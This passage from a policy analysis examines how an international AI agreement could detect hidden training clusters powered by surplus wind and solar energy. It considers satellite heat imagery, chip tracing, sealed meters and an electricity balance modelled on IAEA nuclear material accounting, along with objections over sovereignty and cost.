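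Heat is another possible sign, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A cluster that runs a quarter of the time would be cold in three out of four infrared images. If a satellite passed at random times, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of ten usable images showed the cluster running. Surplus power doesn't come at random, though, and a satellite that always passes at the same time of day could miss every active period.

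Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from cooling fans and compressors, even from an underground site. Koopmanschap and Barten call this a tool for confirming a suspicion rather than searching, because someone has to place the sensors nearby. They expect little from monitoring internet traffic, since the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the cluster.

People may be a better source of evidence, since anyone who builds the site, maintains the machines or writes the software could talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Informants also helped journalists find Bhutan's undisclosed bitcoin mines. However, a small cluster employs fewer people, and they would take a greater risk by talking in a country that punishes leaks severely.

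### Counting chips instead of buildings

A verifier can also start from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors can ask the known owners where their chips are.

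Chip tracing is a stronger check on a state that relies on intermittent power, because such a state needs more chips. With surplus power for a quarter of the year, it would need 400,000 H100s to match 100,000 running continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain untraced, so the intermittent cluster would take 40% of them and the continuous one 10%. If better tracing reduced the untraced total to 300,000, a verifier could rule out the 400,000-chip cluster but not the 100,000-chip one.

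Buying more chips also creates more chances to get caught. Suppose a state acquires chips in batches of 1,000, and the verifier has an independent 1% chance of noticing each batch. The chance that it notices at least one is 63% for 100,000 chips and 98% for 400,000. The state could avoid this extra risk by keeping to 100,000 chips, but its programme would then be much smaller.

The count is most useful if the verifier also controls new production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. They think no state could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. If they are right, the hidden stock can only shrink after the agreement starts, as chips fail and become outdated.

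Inspectors would also have to keep the declared chips in place, for example by installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in future, inspectors could verify a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to messages from servers at known locations. This depends on a secret key inside each chip, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

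### What an agreement could require

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. Six include inspections on request, and five include monitoring power consumption. To address surplus power, an agreement could add four more specific duties.

States could give the verifier hourly data on each large plant's output and curtailment, along with the control room's instructions. For a dam, the data would include the flow through the gates and the turbines. British market records already come close to this for large wind farms.

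The agreement could also require sealed meters at the generators and at the grid connection. The generator meters have to sit before any point where a cable could branch off to an unreported customer. A seal can show evidence of tampering but doesn't prevent it. A large wind base, where groups of turbines feed separate cables, might need dozens of meters.

Loads connected directly to a power plant also need to be declared. The data centres, smelters and hydrogen plants that China wants to supply over private lines could each report their location, purpose and expected consumption. Inspectors could then compare the equipment in each building with the electricity supplied to it.

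Finally, the verifier needs the right to inspect a plant when the data about it are inconsistent. Random inspections would achieve little on their own. If China has 1,400 GW of large wind and solar plants averaging 100 MW each, it has 14,000 plants, and 100 random inspections a year would have a 0.7% chance of reaching the one with the cluster. Inspectors could use plant-level data to choose which plants to visit.

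### The example of nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem with plutonium and uranium. For each nuclear site, inspectors check a balance over a fixed period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. The IAEA therefore compares the difference with the error it expects. An unexplained difference warrants more measurements, questions and inspections, but it does not prove the state has taken any material.

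Two cases show why the distinction matters. In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculated. That was far more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Japanese officials later reduced the gap to 59 kg after reviewing the calculations, and the IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting any. In North Korea, by contrast, samples taken in 1992 did not match the plutonium the government had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the agency took the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

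A balance for a power plant would look like this:

unexplained electricity = metered generation − grid deliveries − declared direct loads − own use and losses − net charging of storage

This balance needs no estimate of the wind or sun, unlike the one based on potential output. For the 2,000 MW wind base, which could generate 2.6 TWh in six months, a combined measurement error of 1% would be 26 GWh. A 130 MW cluster would use about 22 times as much in that time. A cluster would need to draw at least about 6 MW, enough for some 4,600 H100s, to stand out from the error.

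The balance is much less useful for detecting a single violation. An error of 26 GWh could hide more than 70 training runs at the draft treaty's ceiling. Electricity also leaves no stock for inspectors to recount, so they could not reconstruct what happened while a meter was broken. An agreement would have to treat long or repeated meter failures as enough reason for a visit.

### Objections and replies

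Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether verification is technically possible, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop it sooner.

Governments would object that detailed data about their grids could help an enemy choose targets. Satellites have already mapped many of the plants, which partly answers this objection. A sealed device could also calculate the balance on site and send the verifier only a warning when the balance exceeded an agreed limit. The verifier would learn less about the grid, but both sides would have to trust the device.

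States are likely to find inspections harder to accept than sharing data, especially at military sites. Inspectors could agree to look only for AI chips and let the host cover unrelated equipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. That treaty also lets members demand an inspection at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. If states find it too provocative to demand an inspection, the right to do so gives little protection, so it may be better to require a visit automatically whenever the imbalance is large enough.

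The cost would be substantial but not prohibitive. Equipping 14,000 plants with sealed meters and data links would cost $2.8 billion, assuming $200,000 per plant, which is nearly the price of 100,000 H100s. The verifier could begin with the exporting provinces in the north and west, where the estimated surplus is largest. Many plants already measure their own generation, so part of the work would be sealing and checking existing equipment.

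Power companies would complain that hourly data reveal their breakdowns and bidding strategies to competitors. The verifier could keep the data confidential or delay publishing them, as the Texas grid operator does for 60 days. Such a delay would matter little when searching for a programme that runs for years, but it would be far too long to catch a single run.

Scher and Thiergart also expect political resistance to giving inspectors access, and note that fewer governments would have to agree if most AI chips were in a few countries. China and the United States would still have to accept each other's inspectors. A state could refuse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as protecting a military base that takes power directly from a dam. The verifier would then be unable to tell whether the unexplained load was a violation.
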